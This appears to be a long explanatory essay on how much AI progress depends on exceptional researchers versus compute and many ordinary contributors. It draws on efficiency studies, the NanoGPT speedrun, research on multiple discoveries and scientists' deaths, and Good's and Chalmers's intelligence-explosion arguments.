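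Some researchers use published records to estimate how much less compute newer models need for the same score. Others train small models with and without a particular method to measure its effect. Both approaches give very uncertain results, partly because companies rarely reveal how much compute they used. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that better methods and data together reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 10 a year, with a plausible range of 2 to 50.

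Even perfect records wouldn't give a single correct answer, because some methods save more compute in large models than in small ones. Suppose a new design has an efficiency gain of 10 in a small model and 350 in a model trained with 1,000 times as much compute. The table gives the effective compute in each case.

| | Old design | New design |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit of compute | 1 | 10 |
| 1,000 units of compute | 1,000 | 350,000 |

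Effective compute has grown by a factor of 350,000. If the developer bought the chips before adopting the design, the chips contributed a factor of 1,000 and the design a factor of 350. Because these factors multiply, researchers compare their logarithms, which gives compute 54% of the credit (log 1,000 / log 350,000). If the developer adopted the design first, the design contributed a factor of only 10 and the chips a factor of 35,000, which gives compute 82%. The Shapley decomposition, a common compromise, averages over the possible orders and gives compute 68%. This is a reasonable way to share credit, but it doesn't mean the developer would have got 68% of the way without the new design.

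### What separates 809 language models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, asked whether leading companies have private techniques that give them an advantage or just use more compute. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, along with each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult multiple-choice questions. They then fitted the equation

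ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

where *y* is the model's score after a correction for guessing. The period term captures progress that all developers share. The developer term captures whatever lets one company consistently get more out of the same compute, such as better data or engineering, and the remainder is specific to each model.

For the same compute, models from the last period scored about 0.69 higher on this scale than models from the first. Since ten times as much compute adds 0.79, shared progress was worth as much as multiplying compute by

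10^(0.69/0.79) ≈ 7.5

Mertens and colleagues found that, across all 809 models, compute explained 32% of the differences in performance, developers' own techniques 14%, and shared progress about 7%. The other 47% was specific to individual models. Among major developers only, compute explained 45%.

Compute mattered much more for the best models. It accounted for 77% of the performance of Meta's Llama 2 70B, the top model of the first period, and 88% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the top model of the last. GPT-4.5 used roughly 5,000 times as much compute, a far larger factor than the 7.5 from shared progress. According to the equation, the score rose by less than the extra compute alone would have raised it, because GPT-4.5 used its compute inefficiently by OpenAI's standards.

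Methods mattered more for small, cheap models. Among major developers, the compute needed to score 15% fell by a factor of 50, with shared progress and company techniques contributing about equally. Some companies used compute up to 61 times as efficiently as small developers did. Efficiency also varied within companies, where a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th.

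Some of these savings are probably exaggerated. The small model in the 50-fold comparison is Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made by cutting down a larger model and training the result to imitate the original. Its compute figure seems to cover only the imitation training. The compute figures for large private models such as GPT-4.5 are outsiders' estimates, although Mertens and colleagues got similar results without them. They also left out reasoning models, which have since made post-training more important.

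The bigger problem in judging whether exceptional ideas matter is that practically all of these models were transformers, so the transformer can explain almost none of the differences between them. The 88% figure is therefore good evidence about what distinguished the best model of early 2025 from weaker ones, but it doesn't show that compute would have produced GPT-4.5 without the transformer.

### Two ideas that gained value with scale

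*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) covers a longer period, including the invention of the transformer. An earlier study had estimated that better methods made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out which methods were responsible, Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed.

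Most of the improvements saved less than a factor of two each. The individual gains, including the transformer's, multiply to 21.7, but the actual total was 7.9, presumably because some improvements fix the same weakness. At this scale, even generous allowances for better data and other changes that Gundlach and colleagues didn't test bring the total to less than 100, far below 22,000.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers and LSTMs of several sizes. An LSTM, the standard design for language before 2017, reads text one piece at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read. The LSTMs needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformers to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. When they extended this trend to the compute developers used in 2023, they got a 352-fold gain.

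Another gain came from changing how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020 OpenAI researchers had advised putting most of any extra compute into larger models. In 2022 a DeepMind team, whose model was called Chinchilla, found that size and text should grow at the same rate. By 2023 this correction was worth a factor of 3.7, and all the smaller improvements together were worth 2.6. The total is

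352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

On a logarithmic scale, the transformer accounts for 72% of the gain from methods, and the two large changes together account for 88%. These shares leave aside the gain from compute, and the 88% is unrelated to the 88% for GPT-4.5.

The results of the two studies are compatible. If a design becomes more valuable as models grow, a company that keeps using it while buying more chips will progress rapidly without inventing anything new. That progress will appear as an effect of the chips in the equation used by Mertens and colleagues.

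However, the largest model in these experiments had 29 million weights, and the factor of 352 comes from extending a line to roughly 100,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI calls an extrapolation of this size heroic. A slightly different slope would greatly change the result, so the claim that large changes mattered most is more reliable than the exact percentages.

The Chinchilla result probably took less originality than the transformer, which was a new design. It corrected a mistake that the OpenAI researchers had made partly because they tested small models. The DeepMind team found the mistake by training more than 400 models, which took skill and a great deal of money.

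### Better data

Some writers think even these studies give methods too much credit. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren, 2025) compares Llama 2, which was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, with the later Qwen3, which was trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions chosen to raise its test scores.

Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment in which researchers trained small models using different combinations of model designs and text collections published between 2019 and 2025. Replacing the oldest text with the newest made training 12.0 times more efficient, while replacing the oldest design with the newest made it 3.7 times more efficient. If these gains were independent, changing both would make training about 44 times more efficient. But changing both multiplied efficiency by 1.57 a year,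 or only about 15 over six years, so the two improvements overlap and it is unclear how to divide the credit.

The result is fairly encouraging for people without exceptional ideas, because researchers can often find better data through simple filtering experiments. But it may not apply to the largest models. They can learn from huge amounts of mediocre text, and many design changes were valuable mainly because they stopped large training runs from breaking down, which a test on small models can't measure.

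### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, Keller Jordan's contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, has a public record of who made each improvement and how much time it saved. Under the rules in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024), entrants train on eight Nvidia H100 chips and must reach a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text. At that loss, the model gives the correct next piece of text a geometric mean probability of e^−3.28, or about 1 in 27. Entrants can change the model and the training method but not the text, and they must submit enough runs to show that their result wasn't luck.

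The table shows some of the records from the first eight months, in order.

| Change | Kind | Minutes before and after | Speed-up | Credited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary embeddings, tuned learning rate | Imported, tuning | 45 → 31.4 | 1.43 | Jordan |
| Muon | Original | 31.4 → 24.9 | 1.26 | Jordan, Bernstein |
| Several newer design features | Imported | 22.3 → 15.2 | 1.47 | @Grad62304977, Jordan |
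| New version of the PyTorch library | Routine update | 13.1 → 12.0 | 1.09 | Jordan |
| Shortcuts between distant layers, doubled learning rate | Adapted, tuning | 7.8 → 7.2 | 1.08 | @brendanh0gan |
| FlexAttention, a new PyTorch feature | Imported | 7.2 → 5.03 | 1.43 | Koszarsky |
| Lower cap on the model's raw scores | Tuning | 3.57 → 3.40 | 1.05 | Koszarsky |

According to METR (2026), 36 contributors had set 77 records by March 2026 and cut the time to 1.43 minutes, 31 times faster than at the start. Each record improved the time by under 5% on average. METR used an AI model to help sort the records by where their ideas came from. Ideas imported from elsewhere made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ideas 3.0 times and original ideas 1.6 times. On a logarithmic scale, original ideas account for about 14% of the progress.

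METR also judged how deep each idea was. Simple and moderately difficult changes account for a factor of 21 out of 31, or almost 90% on a logarithmic scale. For instance, FlexAttention is sophisticated software, but the contestant mainly had to switch to it.

However, somebody else had to invent the imported ideas first. As contestants ran out of techniques to borrow, they had to invent more. Muon was the only original idea in the first 20 records, but about a third of the later records used original ideas. The contest also started from a transformer, so it measures only what people could add after the most valuable idea was in place.

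### How Muon works

Muon is the speedrun's clearest example of an exceptional idea. When a training program changes a table of weights, the changes usually contain a few strong patterns and many weak ones that have little effect. Muon gives all the patterns roughly the same strength.

Calculating this exactly would take too long. Instead, Muon first scales the changes so that no pattern has a strength *x* above 1, and then replaces each *x* five times with

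3.4445*x* − 4.7750*x*³ + 2.0315*x*⁵

A pattern that starts with a strength of 1 ends at 0.70, and one that starts at 0.1 ends at 0.71, so a tenfold difference almost disappears. The calculation only multiplies and adds tables of numbers, which chips do very quickly. Jordan reports that Muon adds less than 2% to the training time and learns as much from two examples as an older method does from three.

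The speed-up of 1.26 understates Muon's value, because the method also works in models thousands of times larger, such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Most speedrun tricks probably don't work at that scale. Jordan doubts that capping the model's raw scores would help in large models, and *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a post by one of Gundlach's team, finds no record whose value clearly grows with the size of the model. Some of the small improvements have been useful elsewhere, though. Willison (2026) quotes a report that GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, that a model as good now costs about $73, and that many of the latest savings came from the speedrun.

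### Who set the records

Jordan contributed to each of the first nine improvements to the original time, so one person did much of the early work. Others then took over. Many of them use screen names, and nobody has published their qualifications or test scores, so we can't tell from the contest how able they are. The public list also leaves out everyone who tried and failed to set a record.

Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent together with a human. One of these agents, Station, found that one of the program's settings had had no effect for months without anyone noticing. METR judged all four contributions fairly shallow, but no more so than typical recent human ones. Wang (2026) reported on social media in June that an AI system from the company Recursive had cut the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds.

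*Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), by the company Prime Intellect, tested AI agents on a separate track, where contestants try to reach the target in as few training steps as possible and may change only the method for updating weights and a few related settings. The agents ran about 10,000 experiments and reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry at the time. They did this largely by combining and tuning methods that people had already published. When required to come up with genuinely new ideas, they couldn't improve on the starting point.

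People later moved ahead again. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers 153 runs by 18 AI models. The best model, Fable 5, needed 2,726 steps, while the human record by then was 2,600. So tuning and recombining known methods can be enough to set a record, but other people's new ideas soon beat it. The models' failure to invent anything is weaker evidence than it seems, since most human teams would also fail if told to produce an original method within days.

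### Whether the large ideas needed those people

In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), the sociologist Robert Merton argued that most discoveries would have happened without the people who made them. He and Elinor Barber studied 264 discoveries that more than one scientist had made independently. Of these, 179 involved two scientists, 51 involved three, and 34 involved four or more. Merton thought many other discoveries seem to have a single author only because the others working on them gave up when they saw that someone had published first.

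Merton found that the physicist Lord Kelvin had made at least 32 discoveries that other scientists also made. These others were 30 different people, some of them brilliant, like Helmholtz, and some merely good. On this view, others could have replaced Kelvin in each discovery, but it would have taken many scientists to replace him in all of them, so Merton didn't conclude that great scientists are ordinary.

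Different groups in machine learning have often made the same discovery independently. Backpropagation, the procedure that calculates how to correct each weight in a network, is based on a method that Seppo Linnainmaa published in 1970. Paul Werbos proposed using it for neural networks in the 1970s, and at least three other groups arrived at it independently in the mid-1980s. Two teams published variational autoencoders, a way of generating images, within weeks of each other in 2013 and 2014. Residual networks, the subject of the most cited paper of this century, appeared in December 2015, seven months after a Swiss group trained very deep networks with a similar but more complicated design.

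The transformer and Muon were also preceded by similar methods. A month before Google's transformer paper, a Facebook team published a translation model that processed all the words of a sentence in parallel, though by a different mechanism. In 2022 three researchers at the University of Southampton proposed evening out the changes to a network's weights, much as Muon does. Their version used a slower calculation and didn't beat a well-tuned standard method. Jordan's version worked partly because Jeremy Bernstein sent him a draft paper suggesting a faster calculation, and partly because Jordan had tested many details on a small image-recognition task.

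These cases make it likely that somebody else would have found most of the large ideas eventually. But historians notice a discovery that two people made more easily than one that nobody else was close to making. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton also pointed out that chance alone would produce many multiples. Suppose that the number of scientists who make each possible discovery follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for rare, independent events. In that distribution, the ratio of triple to double discoveries is a third of the average number of discoverers. Merton's figures therefore imply an average of

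3 × 51/179 ≈ 0.85

With that average, 43% of possible discoveries would have no discoverer in the period, 36% would have one and 21% would have two or more. Nearly two-thirds of the discoveries made would have a single discoverer. So even if the list of multiples is long, many important ideas could still depend on one person, at least for a while.

The delay could matter a great deal. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer was worth a factor of 77 at the compute levels of 2017, and they cite a growth rate of 4.1 times a year in the compute behind notable models. Without the transformer, developers would have needed

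log 77 / log 4.1 ≈ 3 years

of further growth in compute to make up the difference. The real delay might have been longer, because investors might not have paid for such growth without the transformer's results, or shorter, because a rival design might have appeared within months. Even three years is a long time in AI. Three years before GPT-4 came out in 2023, GPT-3 didn't exist.

### The Ortega hypothesis

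The Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset claimed in *The Revolt of the Masses* (1930) that experimental science owes much of its progress to "men astoundingly mediocre, and even less than mediocre". He thought scientific work had split into tasks so narrow and mechanical that people of modest ability could do them well. Sociologists later turned this into the Ortega hypothesis, the idea that great discoveries depend on many minor ones.

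In *The Ortega Hypothesis* (1972), Jonathan and Stephen Cole tested whether important scientific work depends on many minor contributions. If it does, they reasoned, scientists should often cite minor researchers. But they found that physicists mostly cited a small group of eminent colleagues, even in papers of little importance. The Coles suggested that physics could advance just as fast with far fewer physicists.

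Lutz Bornmann, Félix de Moya Anegón and Loet Leydesdorff used much more data in *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?* (2010). They examined papers published in 2003 in the life, health, physical and social sciences, and the earlier work those papers cited. In every field, highly cited papers referred to other highly cited papers more often than moderately cited papers did. This also counts against the Ortega hypothesis, which predicts that the best papers rely on ordinary work as much as other papers do.

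But citations are a poor record of minor contributions. Michael and Barbara MacRoberts studied papers on the history of genetics and estimated that these papers cited only about 30% of the work that had influenced them. Famous work also attracts citations because it is famous. The problem is worse in machine learning, where researchers rarely cite the engineer who fixed a bug in PyTorch or the people who labelled their data, even if an experiment would have failed without them.

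Small contributions get far more credit in the speedrun than in citations, and they account for most of the speedrun's progress. This supports the Ortega hypothesis for refining a known design, but not for inventing one. Neither the speedrun nor the citation studies do much to test Ortega's claim that mediocre people can do such work. Nearly all the "minor" scientists in the citation studies had trained for years to do research, and nobody knows how the speedrun's contributors compare with the average adult.

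## Whether many ordinary researchers can replace a few exceptional ones

A company that loses its ten best researchers could try to replace them with a hundred ordinary ones. Whether this would work depends on how the work of different people combines. Their efforts may simply add up, except where they duplicate each other. The company may instead need one very good idea, in which case extra people help only by thinking of more ideas. Or some discoveries may be out of reach for ordinary researchers, however many of them there are. Even an ordinary researcher at a leading AI company, though, belongs to a highly selected group.

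### When effort adds up

Twice as many workers can label about twice as many photographs, because one worker's photographs don't depend on another's. In research, more of the added effort is wasted. Economists often assume that *N* people working in parallel achieve as much as *N*^*a* people would if no effort were wasted, where *a* is between 0 and 1. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), an online essay about how fast AI might advance once AI systems do the research, uses an exponent of about 0.7 for a company growing from 800 researchers to 4,000, and 0.3 for one growing from 4,000 to 200,000. On these figures, multiplying the staff by 5 in the first case or by 50 in the second roughly triples what they achieve.

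With exponents like these, it takes many more ordinary researchers to replace a few exceptional ones. A team of ordinary researchers has to be 3^(1/*a*) times as large to match a team whose members are each three times as productive. That is 3 times as large if *a* is 1, meaning no effort is wasted, about 5 times if *a* is 0.7, and 39 times if *a* is 0.3. The exponents are mostly guesses. The closest thing to data in the discussion below the essay is a figure of 0.4, which one participant thought came from studies of software engineering.

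Another reader warned that 1,000 research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over. If there are 20 equally obvious insights and each group finds one at random, 20 groups will find about 13 different insights and 40 groups about 17, so doubling the number of groups adds only about a third more insights. A manager could avoid this duplication by giving each group a different problem, but someone has to be able to identify those problems.

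### When the best idea counts

If a company tries many ideas and keeps only the best, more people help because they have more ideas. But if the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, each tenfold increase in the number of ideas improves the best one by less than the previous increase did. The best of 10 ideas will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2.

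If an exceptional researcher's ideas are on average one standard deviation better than an ordinary researcher's, the best of her ten ideas should be about 2.5 standard deviations above the ordinary mean. Eleven ordinary researchers with ten ideas each could produce one as good. If her ideas are on average two standard deviations better, matching her best one takes about 300 ordinary researchers.

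The bell curve may be the wrong assumption, though. One of the researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) thought the value of experiments probably follows a power law. If ideas worth ten times as much are only ten times rarer, the best of 1,000 ideas will typically be worth a hundred times as much as the best of 10. Adding researchers then helps much more, because someone in a large group will probably happen on an extremely valuable idea.

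All of this assumes that the company can tell which idea is best. If it has enough chips to test every idea properly, it can. Otherwise somebody has to choose, and experienced researchers often disagree about which of two proposals is better. With a bell curve, the expected quality of the chosen idea is the expected best multiplied by the correlation between judged and actual quality. If that correlation is 0.5, choosing from 1,000 ideas gives

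0.5 × 3.2 = 1.6 standard deviations

which is hardly better than properly testing 10. A crowd of ordinary researchers therefore needs either a lot of compute or someone with good research taste.

Within a single project, the weakest team member can affect the result more than the strongest. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) describes an earlier study in which Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated how team members' abilities combine in hundreds of scientific and technological fields. In the median field, a team's productivity was close to the harmonic mean of its members' productivity, an average that low values pull down strongly. If one member has a productivity of 4 and the other has 1, the harmonic mean is 1.6, compared with an ordinary average of 2.5. Two such pairs would produce 3.2 in total, while the same four people would produce 5 if the two stronger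 members worked together and the two weaker members worked together.

An exceptional researcher may add little to a project where weaker colleagues do an equal share of the hardest work. The labelling projects avoided this by giving people with no research training only tasks they could do well.

### Apples out of reach

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare research to picking apples from a tree. They designed the model for AI agents, which seem to find the easy improvements quickly and then get stuck. A robot costs less to run than a human, but it can reach only the low apples. The share of apples still on the tree is

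λe^(−*r*_H *x*_H − *r*_A *x*_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−*r*_H *x*_H)

where λ is the share of apples that the robot can reach, *x*_H and *x*_A are the amounts spent on humans and on AI agents, and *r*_H and *r*_A are the rates at which each finds unpicked apples. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only humans can pick. Both terms shrink exponentially because apples get harder to find as fewer of them remain. If nobody spends anything on humans, the second term stays at 1 − λ forever.

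Cunningham and Shetty don't apply the model to differences between people, so what follows is only an illustration. Suppose ordinary researchers take the robot's place, a small exceptional group takes the humans' place, and the ordinary researchers can reach 70% of discoveries. Suppose also that 100 ordinary researchers make *r*_A *x*_A equal to 1, so that they find 63% of what they can reach, and that the exceptional group makes *r*_H *x*_H equal to 0.2.

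| Ordinary researchers | Discoveries made without the exceptional group | Discoveries made with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 18.1% |
| 100 | 44.2% | 54.4% |
| 200 | 60.5% | 67.7% |
| 500 | 69.5% | 75.1% |
| 1,000 | 70.0% | 75.4% |

A company with 100 ordinary researchers could replace the exceptional group by hiring about 50 more ordinary ones. A company with 500 could not replace the group by hiring any number of ordinary researchers, because at least 30% of discoveries always remain. In this model, exceptional people are easiest to replace when many easy discoveries are left.

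Cunningham and Shetty also work out how to divide a budget. Say that a dollar spent on ordinary researchers finds the discoveries within their reach three times as fast as a dollar spent on exceptional ones. The company should then spend only on ordinary researchers until

*r*_A *x*_A = ln(0.7 × (3 − 1) / 0.3) ≈ 1.54

At that point the ordinary researchers have found 79% of what they are able to find, and every further dollar should go to exceptional researchers. A company can therefore be right both to hire hundreds of ordinary researchers and to pay a few exceptional ones enormous sums.

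### Whether reach stays fixed

Nobody has measured λ for any group of people. The conclusion that no number of ordinary researchers is enough also requires that they have exactly zero chance of making a hard discovery. If they make hard discoveries a hundred times more slowly than easy ones, 2,000 of them would make as many hard discoveries as the exceptional group, which is a lot of people to hire but not an impossible number.

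Ordinary researchers also learn, which can bring more discoveries within their reach. In a second version of the model, Cunningham and Shetty let the robot grow taller as the researchers pick more apples. Suppose that ordinary researchers have made every discovery they can reach, 70% of the total, and that what they learned brings another 10% of the total within reach. If each new batch of discoveries extends their reach by half as much as the batch before, they gain 10 points, then 5, then 2.5 and so on, and never get beyond 90%. If each batch extends their reach by 1.2 times as much, they gain 10, 12 and then more than 14 points, and every discovery is within reach after three rounds.

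In the model, the robot's growth is self-sustaining without help from taller pickers if *f*(λ) × β is greater than 1, where *f*(λ) is how densely apples grow at the robot's current height and β is how much taller the robot gets for each apple. Cunningham and Shetty call this version a proof of concept, and they have no estimate of either number for AI research.

Other people's discoveries can extend someone's reach too. After Google's researchers invented the transformer, thousands of people could improve it, including the contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun. Cunningham and Shetty mention that human discoveries allow agents to make more discoveries, but they leave this out of the basic model. If the effect is strong, exceptional researchers make ordinary ones more useful, and a company that replaced its exceptional researchers with ordinary ones would gradually run out of things for its staff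 to do. The basic model also ignores the shortage of chips for experiments and people's ability to direct their search towards promising areas.

What an average person can contribute depends mostly on the task and on their training. Most people can find nearly all the mistakes in a set of labelled photographs. Someone who has never written a program can find practically none of the possible improvements to an AI training method, and a million such people wouldn't do any better. It is unknown how much more they could find after several years of teaching.

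### SlowCorp

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* compares three imaginary companies. Each has total compute equal to 10 million H100 chips running for a year.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a leading AI company | Like leading AI companies after rapid hiring | Like the world's 100 best |
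| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp represents a company whose AI researchers are as good as the best humans and work 50 times as fast. Many people doubt that it would progress much faster than a company with human staff, because it would have no more chips. The essay argues that SlowCorp would surely be much worse off than NormalCorp despite having the same compute. If so, the similar step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp should help a lot. The essay's guesses are that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves, and that AutomatedCorp would progress around 20 times as fast as NormalCorp.

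SlowCorp has nobody above median frontier quality, which is the most relevant detail here. We can't tell from the tenfold guess how much this matters, because SlowCorp also has a fiftieth of the time and a fifth of the staff. Even allowing for duplicated work, those two changes reduce the available labour by a factor of about 150.

The AI Futures forecasters' assumptions about research taste give a rough idea of the effect of quality alone. If everyone in a company of 1,000 chose their own experiments, giving them all median taste would lower the average by only 9%. If the three best had been directing 30% of the chips, it would lower the average by nearly half. So a company that lost its best people might slow down only slightly, or might take almost twice as long to make the same progress, depending on how much those people had decided for everyone else.

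The essay raises the objection that the best researchers matter more than the median one. SlowCorp loses its best people but keeps the same median, while AutomatedCorp has a much higher median but nobody better than today's best. If progress depends mainly on the top few, losing them could do SlowCorp great damage, and raising the median could help AutomatedCorp surprisingly little. A fairer comparison would make every SlowCorp employee worse by the gap between today's median and best researchers, and every AutomatedCorp employee better by the same amount. The essay avoids this version because AutomatedCorp's best researchers would then be better than any human, which is harder to imagine.

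Another problem, which one reader pointed out, is that today's research methods don't suit SlowCorp's ratio of 625,000 chips per researcher. A company that had always had so many chips and so few people would have automated much more of its work and would lose less from being short of staff. Some of the tenfold slowdown may therefore come from the sudden change in that ratio.

### More staff with the same chips

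If extra researchers have to share the same chips, their value depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. They might get more out of each chip by designing smaller tests or fixing bugs before an expensive run, or they might only lengthen the wait for chips.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this. They assume that research effort is

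(γ*K*^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)*L*^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where *K* is compute for research, *L* is labour and γ sets how much weight compute gets. The important number is σ, the elasticity of substitution. Above 1, labour can largely make up for missing compute. Between 0 and 1 it can do so only up to a limit, and at 0 it can't do so at all. The table shows what extra staff achieve with a fixed number of chips if compute and labour have equal weight and start out in balance.

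| σ | Research effort with 10 times the staff | With 100 times the staff |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times as much | 35 times as much |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times as much | 2.0 times as much |
| 0 | No change | No change |

Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over this period compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies used much more of it per employee. The more easily a company can replace researchers with compute, the more strongly it will respond to such a change in prices, so Whitfill and Wu used the size of the response to estimate σ at 2.58.

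They then tried assuming that, as the largest models grow, experiments must grow too for their results to be useful. Research would then depend on how many experiments of nearly full size a company can afford, and those have become more expensive even though each calculation has become cheaper. With this change, data from the same companies gave an estimate of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0.

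So the same data imply either that a hundred times as many researchers would be extremely useful or that they would be useless. The data are also poor. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption implies that the number of full-size experiments never changed, which especially weakens the second estimate. The first estimate isn't secure either, because it fell to 0.89, below the dividing line of 1, when they calculated the price of compute differently.

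They also treated all labour as equally good, so the estimates show the effect of hiring more people, not better ones. When chips are scarce, a thousand extra researchers might add very little, while one with excellent taste might add a lot by changing which experiments get the chips. The example of a superstar who learns from three experiments where others learn from two relies on the same effect.

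The interviews that Forethought published come closer to testing the effect of adding researchers who are no more skilled. In March 2024, its interviewers asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine each of their colleagues replaced by 30 digital copies with the same skills. Each copy would think 30 times as fast as the original, so together they would do 900 times as much mental work. The researchers estimated that AI progress would be between 2 and 20 times as fast, and most named the time that experiments take to run as the main limit. The interviewers found the five through their own contacts, and the researchers stressed how uncertain they were.

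They expected the extra labour to help most where coding takes longer than computing, as it often does in small experiments and in fine-tuning, where developers train an existing model a little further for a particular purpose. The copies could also watch experiments constantly, stop hopeless ones early and write better training data. However, one researcher thought that most progress comes from exceptional experiments that companies are already running. Another thought that noisy results limit how good anyone can get at choosing experiments, and that many people are already good at it. If so, even a superb researcher could make only limited gains with the same chips.

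Jones shows how severe such limits can be. In one example, research tasks combine as a harmonic mean, and machines do the tasks that account for a third of spending. Even if the machines became infinitely productive, progress would speed up by a factor of only

(1 − 1/3)^−2 = 2.25

because the other tasks would hold it back, just as Amdahl's law limits what extra engineers can add.

### When a leading scientist dies

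Economists have studied what scientists do after an eminent colleague dies mid-career. These studies offer only indirect evidence, but no AI company has tested replacing its best researchers with many ordinary ones.

In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) studied 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly while still active. They compared the scientists' co-authors with similar researchers whose eminent co-authors were still alive. After the death, the co-authors' output, adjusted for journal quality, fell by 5% to 8% and didn't recover. It also fell when the economists excluded papers written with the dead scientist. The scientists who died had an average of 47 co-authors each in the data, so each death led to a combined loss equal to the output of two to four co-authors, in addition to the loss of the scientist's own work.

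Co-authors seem to have suffered mainly from losing the star's ideas. Those who worked on the most similar topics lost 12.2%. Those whose star had sat on funding panels, or who had worked at the same institution as the star, didn't lose measurably more than others. The deaths of heavily cited scientists did more damage, but the deaths of especially well-funded ones didn't. The economists couldn't rule out every other kind of influence, such as a star's friendships with journal editors.

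These results suggest that collaborators couldn't replace an exceptional colleague even when they had years to try. The number of papers published in a field as a whole held up much better. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) followed the narrow fields in which 452 leading life scientists had worked before they died. Former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in these fields than in similar fields whose stars were still alive, and everyone else published 8.6% more. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers before the deaths, so the increase made up for their decline.

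The newcomers' work was also good. The number of their papers among the most cited 1% in all of medicine and biology rose by about 38%, while the number of little-cited papers hardly changed. Most of the growth came from papers that drew on work from outside the field and didn't build on the dead star's, although papers that cited the star also became more common. Almost none of the stars had controlled funding or journals, so the economists think outsiders stayed away mainly because they didn't want to challenge someone so eminent. If they are right, an exceptional researcher can make close colleagues more productive while discouraging other people from trying different approaches.

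This is good evidence that a field can manage without a particular exceptional person. It is much weaker evidence that ordinary people can replace exceptional ones, because the newcomers were mostly established scientists from other fields and some may have been exceptional themselves. Their old fields may also have produced fewer papers after they left, a loss the study didn't count. And everybody could still use the dead scientists' published discoveries.

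Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields organised differently from the life sciences, where most researchers work in small, fairly independent groups. They contrast this with particle physics, where equipment is so expensive that a few huge teams do most of the work. Research on the largest AI models is more like particle physics in this respect. An outsider who wanted to take AI research of this kind in a new direction after a leading researcher left would first have to persuade a company to provide the chips.

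## What follows for AI systems as able as an average person

With enough chips, a company could run a million copies of one AI model, which it can't do with a human researcher. Many forecasts of what this would lead to start from the argument that humans build AI systems, so a system at human level could build them too, including a better version of itself, and that version could repeat the process.

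This argument uses "human level" to mean both the level of the people who build AI systems and the level of an average adult. The people who build AI systems are trained researchers and engineers from a highly selected group. A system as able as an average adult would be much less able than they are, and might be no better than an average adult at their work.

### Human level in Good's and Chalmers's arguments

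The mathematician I. J. Good was one of the first to make the argument. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he expected an "explosion" once people had a machine "good enough" to design a better one, which leaves open how good it has to be. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Such a machine would by definition be better at AI research than the best human researcher, so we can't infer from this later argument what a machine of average ability could do.

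The philosopher David Chalmers made the steps explicit. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguished three kinds of system.

| Term | Definition | Who builds it |
|---|---|---|
| AI | At least as intelligent as an average human | People |
| AI+ | More intelligent than the most intelligent human | People, by extending the method that produced AI |
| AI++ | At least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse | AI+ systems and their successors |

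The average human appears only in the first row. Chalmers expects people to get from AI to AI+ by continuing to improve whatever method worked, for instance with a better learning algorithm and more training. In his argument, AI systems take over designing their successors only once they are more intelligent than any human. The argument therefore doesn't depend on a system of average ability being any good at AI research, and it isn't evidence that such a system would be.

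Chalmers also considers brain emulation, a detailed computer simulation of a particular person's brain. An emulation of an average adult would be the purest case of an AI system of average ability. Making the simulation more accurate wouldn't make it more intelligent. Chalmers thinks emulated brains might still speed up the path to AI+ if they ran on faster hardware or in large clusters. Whether they would depends on whose brains were emulated and what those people had learned.

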